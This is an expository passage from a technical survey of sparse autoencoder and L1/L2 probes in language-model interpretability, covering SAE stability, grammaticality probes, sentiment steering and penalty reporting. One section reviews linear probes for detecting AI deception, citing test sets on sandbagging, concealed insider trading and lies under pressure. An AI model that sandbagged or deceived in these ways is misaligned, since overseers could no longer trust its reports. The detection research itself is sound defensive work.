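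An ordinary dense probe can reveal the same fault. The team ran the L2 probe trained on the ChatGPT dataset over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too was most active on punctuation. The SAE's advantage is mostly convenience, because public databases already describe many latents. But an SAE probe can also separate several shortcuts, which a dense probe combines into one overall score.

They also found a latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences, including some that CoLA, a dataset of grammaticality judgements, labels as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of CoLA's labels. On these disputed sentences, the latent did better than a 128-latent probe, which did considerably better than L2 logistic regression. But this comparison favours the single latent. There are only two possible labels, so a classifier counts as right on a disputed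 sentence exactly when it disagrees with CoLA, and a probe that has learned CoLA's labels less well will tend to score higher. Across all the sentences, the three classifiers were about equally accurate when judged by the majority vote.

### Tests with known features

No one knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to tell whether SAE probes fail because of the SAE or because the features aren't directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, remove this uncertainty by generating activations from known features. Their artificial layer has 768 neurons and 16,384 features, each feature with its own direction. An activation vector is a constant vector plus the directions of the features present (about 34 on average), each scaled by the feature's strength. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a broader one does, such as "golden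 retriever" with "dog".

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations and matched each latent to the feature with the closest direction. They counted a latent as predicting its feature whenever the latent's activation was above zero. The best SAE design reached a mean F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for L2 logistic probes on the raw activations.

No one trained an L1 probe on the latents, so the difference of about 0.09 doesn't measure the effect of choosing L1 over L2. The logistic probes were trained on 1.6 million labelled samples, with a threshold tuned separately for each feature. The SAE was trained without labels, and each prediction came from one latent with a threshold fixed at zero. The two averages also cover different features, since the logistic probes predicted the 4,096 most common ones, while each latent was scored on whichever feature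 it matched. An L1 probe trained with labels and using a few latents per feature might well score above 0.88.

The benchmark shows that SAEs can fail even when every feature is a direction. Its SAEs have a quarter as many latents as there are features, which probably contributes to the failure because a latent can reduce the reconstruction error by mixing several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width on the grounds that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features.

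Changes to the SAE's training and encoder can close most of the gap. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a later blog post on the same benchmark, reports that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 redesigned the SAE with occasional human guidance and raised its F1 to 0.97. Four of the five changes affect only the training. The fifth is a new encoder that subtracts the first reconstruction from the input and uses the remainder to correct the latents. But Claude optimised directly for F1, which can be computed only when the true features are known. According to the post, tests on language models have been inconclusive so far, and some of the gain may be specific to this benchmark.

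*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares SAEs, which compute latents in one step, with sparse coding, which searches for the best few latents for each input separately. With an L1 penalty, this search is a lasso on each input, with the decoder directions as predictors. In a toy example with three latents, the training data paired latent 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. Even an SAE trained on the true latents failed on the missing combination, while sparse coding recovered all three. So if a dense probe beats an SAE probe on unfamiliar text, that is only weak evidence against a sparse basis, because the SAE's encoder may be the cause.

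### Would a second autoencoder have the same latent?

Probe accuracy depends little on the choice of SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs and found a slight but not statistically significant improvement in newer ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* rates one version of k-sparse probing as the most reliable measure of SAE quality it tested, but even that measure is poor at separating variants of the same design. Two SAEs may therefore support equally good probes even if their latents differ.

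In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured how many latents two SAEs share. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the latents one-to-one twice, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. The table shows the percentage of latents that had the same partner in both pairings, and the percentage that also had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that partner in both. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK.

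| SAE design | Training tokens | Same partner | Same partner and cosine of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2 | 28.4 |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1 | 41.1 |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3 | 47.3 |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2 | 16.9 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5 | 28.9 |

A match under the looser measure is weak evidence that two latents have similar meanings. One latent for words about cancer and medical research was paired with one that responds to mathematical expressions and code. Even with 50 million tokens, fewer than half of the latents had a close match in the reference SAE.

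Probing accuracy changed much less. In one ReLU configuration, probes on a single latent averaged 75.6% with the SAE trained on 5 million tokens and 80.5% with the reference SAE. A researcher could therefore replace the SAE, get similar accuracy and report a different latent.

These SAEs differ in how much data they saw, so the low percentages may partly reflect too little training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed, and counted how often each latent had a match in the others. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Their criterion for a match is easier to meet because it compares only decoder directions and requires a cosine of 0.7.

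About 12 of 16 latents drawn at random would have a match in another of these SAEs, but a probe's latents are not a random sample. The stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and the unstable ones on 0.18%, and selection by mean difference favours frequently active latents. Descriptions of unstable latents also mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation more often. A probe's top latents are therefore probably more stable than average, but neither study tested this. A researcher who wants to name a latent could train a second SAE and repeat the whole selection.

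Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents span much the same subspace in each SAE. A probe's overall direction may therefore be more reproducible than its list of latents. Suppose a probe on one SAE gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two latents, with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). A probe on another SAE gives a weight of 0.71 to a single latent with direction (0.71, 0.71). The weighted sum of the decoder directions is about (0.5, 0.5) in both cases.

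### From 82 weights to one direction

An informal experiment posted on an online forum does this calculation with a real probe. Its author wrote 64 pairs of sentences, one about AI or computers and the other about people or older methods, such as "Large language models generate text" and "Authors write novels by hand". He recorded the activations of about 16,000 latents in layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, kept the 2,000 that individually best separated the two kinds of sentence, and trained an elastic net on them. The penalty selected by cross-validation was pure L1, which left 82 non-zero weights. The probe correctly classified every training sentence and 88.5% of the validation sentences.

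The probe uses only 82 of 16,000 latents, but that is still a lot for a dataset of 128 sentences. The reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with 23 correct answers on 26 test sentences, which would leave 102 for training. A probe with 82 fixed latents and a bias can fit any labelling of up to 83 sentences in general position, so the perfect training score means little. A score of 23 out of 26 has a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 98%.

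The weights are easy to read, but they don't clearly define AI. The largest, 0.0474, is on a latent described as innovation and technology development. The latent described as artificial intelligence comes twelfth, with 0.0129, and one for fortune cookies and superstitions has −0.0155. The ten largest weights make up only 42% of the total absolute weight.

To turn the weights into one direction in activation space, the author multiplied each latent's decoder direction by its weight and added up the results:

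s = 0.0474 × direction 10996 + 0.0261 × direction 1085 − 0.0155 × direction 11485 + …

with one term for each of the 82 latents. The result has one entry per coordinate of the layer, like the weight vector of an ordinary linear probe, and is no longer sparse in those coordinates.

However, the probe's effective direction in h can differ from s, because the encoder sets many latents to zero, and which ones depends on the input. Suppose two latents have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder uses the same directions, and the probe's weights are 1 and −1. Then s = (0.4, −0.8). The probe's output varies with h along s if both latents are active, but along (1, 0) if only the first is. Because the two directions overlap, adding s to h when both latents are active changes them by 0.4 and −0.4, rather than by the probe's weights of 1 and −1.

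When the model was steered by subtracting 2,000 times s at layer 16, it produced text such as "a woman of the sea" when asked what it was, but still answered yes when asked whether it was an AI. Without a comparison with random directions of the same length, this shows only that subtracting a large multiple of s disrupts the output, not that the 82 latents capture the model's concept of AI.

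## Grammaticality probes and how recent studies choose a penalty

"The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake, so a language model may assign it a higher probability than many grammatical sentences with unusual meanings. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear probe can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's own probabilities can. Their main probe uses an L2 penalty, and they then use an L1 penalty to find out how few neurons the probe needs.

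### Training on damaged sentences

Wang and colleagues made their own training data and used human grammaticality judgements only for testing. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and books, then damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. A language model judged 93.72% of a sample of the damaged sentences ungrammatical, so the label "ungrammatical" is probably wrong for about one in 16 of them.

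The probe's input is a single layer's activation vector at the last token, which is usually a punctuation mark. Wang and colleagues standardised each neuron using the training data, tried eight penalty strengths from 0.25 to 32, and chose the strength and the layer by AUC on a fifth of the sentences. Middle layers did best. They trained the probe on up to 80,000 sentences, and each layer had at most 4,096 neurons, so the probe had far too little capacity to fit arbitrary labels.

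They tested it on three English benchmarks. BLiMP has pairs of sentences that differ slightly, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". CoLA and SyntaxGym label sentences individually. The baseline is the model's average log-probability per token. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the baseline, then the probe. Where both ends of an interval round to the same number, the table shows only that number.

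| Model | BLiMP, pairs ranked correctly | BLiMP, AUC | CoLA, AUC | SyntaxGym, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 / 0.84–0.85 | 0.60–0.61 / 0.76 | 0.68–0.70 / 0.81–0.82 | 0.51–0.55 / 0.61–0.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.75 / 0.88 | 0.58 / 0.79 | 0.62–0.65 / 0.79–0.81 | 0.49–0.54 / 0.67–0.71 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.79–0.80 / 0.80–0.81 | 0.61–0.62 / 0.71–0.72 | 0.68–0.70 / 0.74–0.76 | 0.52–0.56 / 0.55–0.60 |

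The probe's advantage over probability on BLiMP is larger when the task is to rank unrelated sentences than when it is to compare the two sentences in a pair. This makes sense because the sentences in a pair have similar words and lengths, so the effects of wording and length on probability mostly cancel. But probability did better than the probe in all six models on pairs that test ellipsis (leaving out words that the context supplies).

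These errors are quite unlike random insertions and deletions, so the results are good evidence that the probe learned to do more than spot damaged text. The probe also did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences ("The actor won the award") from implausible but grammatical ones ("The actor won the battle"). Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with log-probability (0.09 to 0.47).

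Adding log-probability as an input did not consistently improve the probe. This is weaker evidence that the probe measures something separate from log-probability, because the activations already contain much of that information. A ridge probe predicted log-probability from the activations with an R² of 0.51 to 0.73.

### Transfer to other languages

Wang and colleagues tested the English-trained probes on six other languages, using two Llama and two Gemma models. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe had a higher AUC than probability in Swedish (0.83 vs 0.66), Japanese (0.70 vs 0.59) and Chinese (0.67 vs 0.58). The probe's advantage was much smaller in Llama-3.2-1B, at one point in Dutch and zero in Japanese. On matched Dutch pairs, probability outperformed the probe in all four models.

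Probes trained on the other languages transferred poorly, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.60 in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper suggests that English dominates the models' representations, but the difference may come from the training data, because the English probe was trained on damaged sentences and the others on the human-labelled benchmarks.

### About ten neurons

For the L1 experiments, Wang and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one vector, which has about 131,000 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. They adjusted the L1 penalty λ until the share of non-zero weights was close to a target between 0.01% and 0.5%, so λ set the number of neurons, much as k does in a k-sparse probe. They then trained an L2 probe on the selected neurons alone and compared it with L2 probes on 30 random sets of the same size.

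Even the smallest sets, of about ten neurons, predicted grammaticality well on BLiMP. The random sets also did clearly better than chance, but fell further behind as the sets got smaller. Wang and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over most layers, but a small subset of neurons carries a disproportionate share of it and might be enough. Both conclusions can hold, as they did for the sentiment neuron.

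The paper's "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are close to arbitrary. Ten of them may be enough for decoding even if they aren't specialised for grammar. The selected neurons came from many layers, with a high concentration in the last. Neighbouring layers contain nearly the same information, so the lasso's choice between them may be unstable. The paper doesn't report repeating the selection on new sentences, which would test this, or refitting without the selected neurons, which would show whether others could replace them.

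### A dense detector for deception

A detector doesn't need to identify neurons, so it can use an L2 penalty just to improve prediction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on a deception probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues report that the 2025 probe had AUCs above 0.96 on tests of behaviours such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation) and concealing insider trading, but sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

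The training data consist of true and false statements paired with two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. The response is the same in both cases, and the probe has to predict which instruction preceded it. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. They average the layer 20 activations of Gemma 2 9B over the remaining tokens, standardise them, and use an L2 penalty with λ = 1.

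About 200 statements give roughly 400 training examples for 3,584 neurons, so many weight vectors probably fit the data perfectly, and the penalty determines which one the probe learns. Natarajan and colleagues chose λ by sweeping over training set-ups and scoring them on deceptive and honest responses from three other datasets. That is a sensible way to choose λ for a detector that must work on new kinds of deception, but we can learn little about the weights from it.

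With the original instructions, the probe had an average AUC of 0.689 over ten test datasets. It scored 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure, where it tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than the lies. The best single alternative set of instructions raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best instructions separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice used the test results, so the figure overstates what a user could expect.

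Probes trained on part of each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The labels were therefore linearly decodable, and the main difficulty was finding a direction that transfers. In an analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the layer explained 2.7%. The analysis did not include penalty strength as a factor, so its share is unknown.

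### A lasso with almost no penalty

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, use L1-penalised probes on a very different model, OpenVLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. The probes use its activations to predict how the model's embedding of the scene (its initial representation of the image) will change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. The data are 66,931 steps from 400 episodes, split in time order into 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing.

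A grid search on the validation data selected λ = 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁸ for all the best probes. For standardised data, the lasso would drop a neuron only if its covariance with the remaining error was about 10⁻⁸ or less. Each of the four sets of tasks has about 12,000 training steps, so an unrelated neuron would typically have a chance correlation of about 0.01. A penalty this weak would therefore leave almost every weight nonzero. The optimiser, Adam, also rarely makes a weight exactly zero.

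The paper doesn't state how it scales the activations and targets, however, and the scaling could change the conclusion. If both had standard deviations of 0.001, a chance correlation of 0.01 would be a covariance of 10⁻⁸, and the penalty would matter. Without a count of non-zero weights, we can't tell from the use of lasso whether these probes are sparse.

Molinari and colleagues base their claims on the probes' predictions rather than their weights. The best probes had a test R² of 0.09 to 0.18 for the next step and 0.52 to 0.67 for 30 steps ahead. These probes outperformed probes trained on the embeddings alone, which the researchers take as evidence that OpenVLA has an internal model of how the world changes.

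That conclusion needs a stronger baseline. OpenVLA's activations presumably contain the movement it is about to make, and a probe could learn from the training data how such movements change the scene. The world model would then be in the probe rather than in OpenVLA. A probe trained on both the embedding and the chosen action would be a fairer comparison. Most of the best probes also received both the embeddings and the activations, so they had more inputs than the baseline.

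### L1 against overfitting, trees for selection

In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) use an L1 probe but select neurons by a different method. They wanted to make three language models write more positive or negative text in 11 languages. For training data, they used lists of strongly positive and negative words and phrases, either in English alone or in all 11 languages.

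1. They train an L1 logistic probe on each layer's standardised activations and rank the layers by how well the probe predicts sentiment. The paper states that the penalty is there only to reduce overfitting.
2. In each layer, they train 100 small decision trees with the software package XGBoost and keep every neuron that any tree uses.
3. During text generation, they add the difference between the positive and negative class means to the activations, but only for the selected neurons.

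Each tree has at most three levels, and therefore seven splits, so the trees can select at most 700 of the 2,560 or 3,072 neurons. Sparsity therefore depends on the number and depth of the trees, and λ has no direct effect on it. Near-duplicate neurons are still a problem, because once the trees have split on one, the other adds little.

Laurent and colleagues compared the neurons they selected with random ones in the same layers. In Gemma 3, steering towards a target sentiment in Hausa succeeded 66% of the time with the selected neurons and 17% with the same number of random neurons. As in Antverg and Belinkov's comparison of rankings, they matched the number of neurons but not the size of the shift, which was probably larger for the selected neurons.

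The English and multilingual word lists led to quite different sets of neurons. In the middle layer the paper examined for each model, the Jaccard overlap (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either) was at most 0.34. Two random sets of 700 neurons out of 2,560 would overlap by about 0.16. Laurent and colleagues conclude that the two set-ups steer distinct internal pathways.

Their own results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that many correlated neurons can serve the same function. In Gemma 3, the English and multilingual steering directions are almost parallel, with a cosine similarity above 0.98. When they applied a rescaled English direction in Hausa, it achieved the target sentiment 61.3% of the time with the layers and neurons selected from English and 61.4% with those selected from all languages. Selecting neurons from two random halves of the English list would show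 how much overlap to expect when the language stays the same.

### Reading a reported penalty

The table shows what these four studies report about their main probes. It uses each paper's own symbol for the penalty strength.

| | Wang and colleagues | Natarajan and colleagues | Molinari and colleagues | Laurent and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | L2 | L2 | L1 | L1 |
| Strength | α from 0.25 to 32, final value not given | λ = 1 | λ = 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁸ | C = 1 |
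| Scaling | Standardised | Standardised | Not stated | Standardised |
| Training examples | Up to 80,000 | About 400 | About 12,000 per set of tasks | Number of words not given |
| Neurons per layer | 2,048–4,096 | 3,584 | 4,096 | 2,560–3,072 |
| Choice of strength | AUC on held-out sentences | Sweep over training set-ups | Grid search on validation data | Fixed |
| Overlap of selected neurons | Not reported | No selection | No selection | Between word lists only |

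The strengths are not directly comparable. C is a setting in the software library scikit-learn that multiplies the sum of the errors over all examples, so a larger C means a weaker penalty. In a loss that averages the errors over n examples, C corresponds to λ = 1/(C × n). At C = 1, λ is 0.005 with 200 examples but 0.0001 with 10,000, so the same C gives a weaker penalty as the dataset grows.

The same issue makes Wang and colleagues' penalty hard to interpret. Their formula averages the error, so even α = 0.25 would be fairly strong, and α = 32 would bring the weights close to the difference of class means. If the software sums the errors instead, the penalty is up to 80,000 times weaker and the weights could look very different, though the reported accuracy is the same either way.

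Scaling the activations matters as much as the choice of C. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of content filters, uses C = 1 with 200 examples and doesn't scale the activations. Transformer activations often grow in later layers, so a probe there can use smaller weights, and the same C penalises it less. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the probe's inputs are 97 to 184 principal components, so each weight applies to a mixture of neurons.

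Some studies give enough detail for readers to check how they chose the penalty strength. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) lists five values of C, describes the cross-validation and reports which values were selected. With 3,000 examples, these were mostly strong penalties, such as C = 0.01, which corresponds to λ = 0.033. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) fixes C at 0.5 but repeats the analysis with other values. Its probes on many inputs kept improving as the penalty grew stronger, so the paper can fairly call its accuracy results conservative. This is also a reason not to interpret the weights at C = 0.5, because a better probe would have different weights.

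### Do the same neurons come back?

For claims about particular neurons, the most useful extra figure is how often the probe selects the same neurons from new samples. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* uses this figure to choose its penalty. It repeats the L1 selection 15 times for each of 36 combinations of C and sample size, on text from six generators. Among the settings that select at least 50 neurons, it picks the one whose lowest overlap across the generators is highest. The chosen setting has average Jaccard overlaps of 0.68 to 0.75. At 0.68, two lists of 50 neurons would share about 40.

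Overlap can't be the only criterion, because a penalty strong enough to remove every neuron gives an empty list each time, which counts as perfect agreement in the study. The minimum of 50 neurons rules this out. With C fixed at 0.005, overlap rose steadily with the number of texts, so a neuron list from a few hundred examples is less trustworthy than one from several thousand.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) applies a similar check to neurons that an L1 probe selected for predicting false answers in Gemma 3 4B. Across five resamples of each of three datasets, the average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.69. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. On each dataset, at most a quarter of the selected neurons were among the top neurons of an L2 probe. The paper concludes that the neurons are predictive but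 are not the only location of the signal.

A neuron that recurs in every sample may still only cancel noise, so researchers also need to compare the selected neurons with random ones. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) does this for medical hallucinations in four language models. Its L1 probes kept 1,619 to 3,806 neurons and had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.85. Random sets of neurons scored within about 0.01 of the L1 probes in every model, and slightly higher in two.
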